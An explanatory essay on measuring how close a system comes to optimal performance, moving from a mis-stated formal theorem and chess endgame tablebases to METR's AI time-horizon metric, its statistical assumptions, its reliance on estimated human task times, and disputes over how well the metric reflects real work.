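Even a short statement can go wrong. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. Suppose someone formalises it as follows:

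for every N, there are different primes p and q, both greater than N, with q − p ≤ 2.

This looks right, but it doesn't require q to be the larger number. Anyone can choose two different primes above N and call the smaller one q. Then q − p is negative, and the statement is trivially true. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, although it proves nothing about twin primes. Adding the condition that q is greater than p would fix this.

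Mathematicians can usually catch such mistakes by reading the statement closely, though this takes longer when the statement depends on hundreds of earlier definitions. The problem is harder outside mathematics. For example, an engineer could prove that a courier program always finds the quickest route on its map. The proof would hold even if the map left out a tunnel, and it would not cover unmeasured outcomes such as broken parcels.

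A checker also gives only a pass or a fail. It can't show whether a proof is illuminating, or whether a system that proved 60 of 100 open conjectures could have proved more. Some of the other 40 may be false or unprovable from the usual axioms. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so nobody knows how far short of it the system fell, even though all 60 proofs are certainly valid.

### Chess positions with a known best result

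Perfect play is known for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. To find it, a program starts with every possible checkmate and works backwards, marking the positions from which one side can force a win. The remaining positions are draws. The results are stored in databases called endgame tablebases.

In chess positions where the result of perfect play is known, a researcher can measure exactly how far a player or program falls short of it. For example, a test could use 1,000 positions that White can win with perfect play, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Playing White against a perfect opponent, strong players might win 850 and draw 150, for 925 points, while a chess program might win 990 and draw 10, for 995. The program would lead the players by 70 points and be five short of perfect. If it later won all 1,000, the researcher would know that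 no player or program could do better on this test.

The database rates each move as if both players will play perfectly from then on. If five moves all lead to a draw, it rates them equally, even if one sets a trap that most people would fall into. A program that chooses the trap will win more games against people than one that picks among the five at random, but the database's ratings don't reflect this advantage.

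Some forced wins in chess take more than 500 moves, but in competition a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The same position can therefore be a win in one database and a draw in another that takes this rule into account. No such database exists for positions with all 32 pieces on the board. The best programs beat every human player at full chess, but nobody knows how far they fall short of perfect play.

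### Human time as a unit of difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form,

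P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a two-hour task, 50 per cent on an eight-hour task and 20 per cent on a 32-hour task.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals average about five years' experience but have little background on each task, so someone already familiar with the project would often be faster.

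A model with an eight-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so it doesn't necessarily work for eight hours. Its reliability also varies across tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

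The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

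METR's time horizons also depend on who the human testers were and which of their attempts are counted. Averaging only successful attempts leaves out people who gave up or failed, and who might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but this has not been tested.

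### When models catch up with the testers

These measurements get harder as models improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, so few failures showed where its limit lay. Longer tasks were also more likely to have a guessed human time instead of a measured one. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

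Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded with harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. Once a model outperforms these people on an optimisation task, the human scores no longer show how much room for improvement is left.

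Timing people on longer tasks quickly becomes expensive. To have three people complete each of 50 tasks lasting 27 hours, METR would have to pay for about 4,000 hours of skilled work, plus the time of everyone who failed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. A 27-hour horizon therefore partly measures how long people think a task would take, and they may guess poorly for work they have never done. A task that no person can complete has no human time to measure.

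METR also added tasks that require judgment, which people have to score. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR to use. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though the best model's work was "borderline above the bar", and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. These scores measure something that a time horizon leaves out, but they again depend on human judges, and there are too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve.

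Ordinary work may be harder for models than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on tasks inside AI companies with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the gap is large enough that a firm could not safely use a horizon measured on self-contained software tasks to decide how much of its work to hand over to a model.
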